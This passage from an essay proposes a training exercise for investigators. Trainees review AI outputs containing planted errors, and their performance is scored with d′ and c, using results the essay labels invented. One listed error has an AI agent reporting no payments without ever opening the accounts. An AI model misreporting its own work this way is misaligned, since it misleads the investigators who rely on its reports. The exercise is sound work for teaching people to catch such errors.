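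AI could also coach juniors on their own attempts. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. A junior could write an assessment alone and then ask an assistant which documents they had overlooked, though a senior would need to check that the assistant's criticisms were sound.

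Juniors will also need to cope when the AI is unavailable. In *Balancing Performance and Cognitive Dependence*, Delaporte (2026) recommends that armed forces train both with and without AI, which is sensible advice for investigators too.

### An exercise with planted errors

An agency can train its staff and measure the results with a single exercise built on closed cases in which later evidence established the facts. The design below draws on the studies above, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

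Staff first prepare three packs of similar difficulty. Each contains 40 AI outputs about closed cases that the trainees didn't work on, along with the files needed to check them. Thirty outputs are right and ten are wrong. Some of the wrong ones should be mistakes the system really made, and instructors can plant the rest in copies of good outputs:

- a match to a different person with the same name
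- a real document cited for something it doesn't state
- a share register that was out of date by the time of the contract
- a report that finds no payments because the agent never opened the accounts
- a confident answer to a question that the files can't settle

For each output, trainees record the probability that it is right, whether they accept or reject it, and what they checked. They work to a realistic time limit, because almost anyone can find errors given enough time. Half start with pack A and half with pack B.

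Training takes place between the packs. Instructors show examples of each kind of error and the record that exposes it, then give trainees practice outputs with immediate feedback. A comparison group works through both packs but takes the training later, which separates the effect of training from the effect of practice. The image experiment had no such group for its analysts.

To score the packs, the agency can use the formulas for d′ and c, with H as the share of wrong outputs that a trainee rejects and F as the share of right outputs that the trainee rejects. These results are invented:

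| | Wrong outputs rejected (of 10) | Right outputs rejected (of 30) | Correct decisions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5 | 3 | 80% | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| After training that only adds suspicion | 8 | 10 | 70% | 1.27 | −0.21 |
| After training that improves judgment | 8 | 3 | 88% | 2.12 | 0.22 |

Both kinds of training raise the number of errors caught from five to eight, so they would look equally effective if only caught errors were counted. But trainees who had only become more suspicious made more mistakes overall than before. Their d′ (the ability to tell errors from correct outputs) hardly changed, while their c (the threshold for flagging an error) fell sharply.

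If a trainee rejects all ten wrong outputs, Z has no finite value. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the number of outputs in every calculation, so ten out of ten becomes 10.5 out of 11. The probabilities trainees wrote down allow a separate check on their calibration.

One pack has only ten wrong outputs, too few to rank individuals. With 20 trainees, the agency has 200 decisions about wrong outputs, so it can judge the course much better than it can judge any one trainee. The agency should use scores to guide coaching but not to decide promotions, because that would give trainees a reason to pass the answers on to colleagues.

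Three months later, everyone works through pack C, which shows how much of the gain has lasted. Adding a few outputs from an unfamiliar kind of case, such as a computer intrusion for people who trained on fraud, would show whether the skill carries over. To look for erosion, the agency can have trainees work on a closed case without AI every six months and compare their results. The comparison should include some people who rarely use AI, since scores can drift for other reasons.

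A quarter of the outputs in these packs are wrong, which may be a much higher rate than trainees see in daily work. Instructors should tell trainees the real error rate for each kind of task before they return to work, so that they don't reject good outputs. Instructors should also keep the doctored copies away from live systems, where someone could mistake a planted error for evidence.
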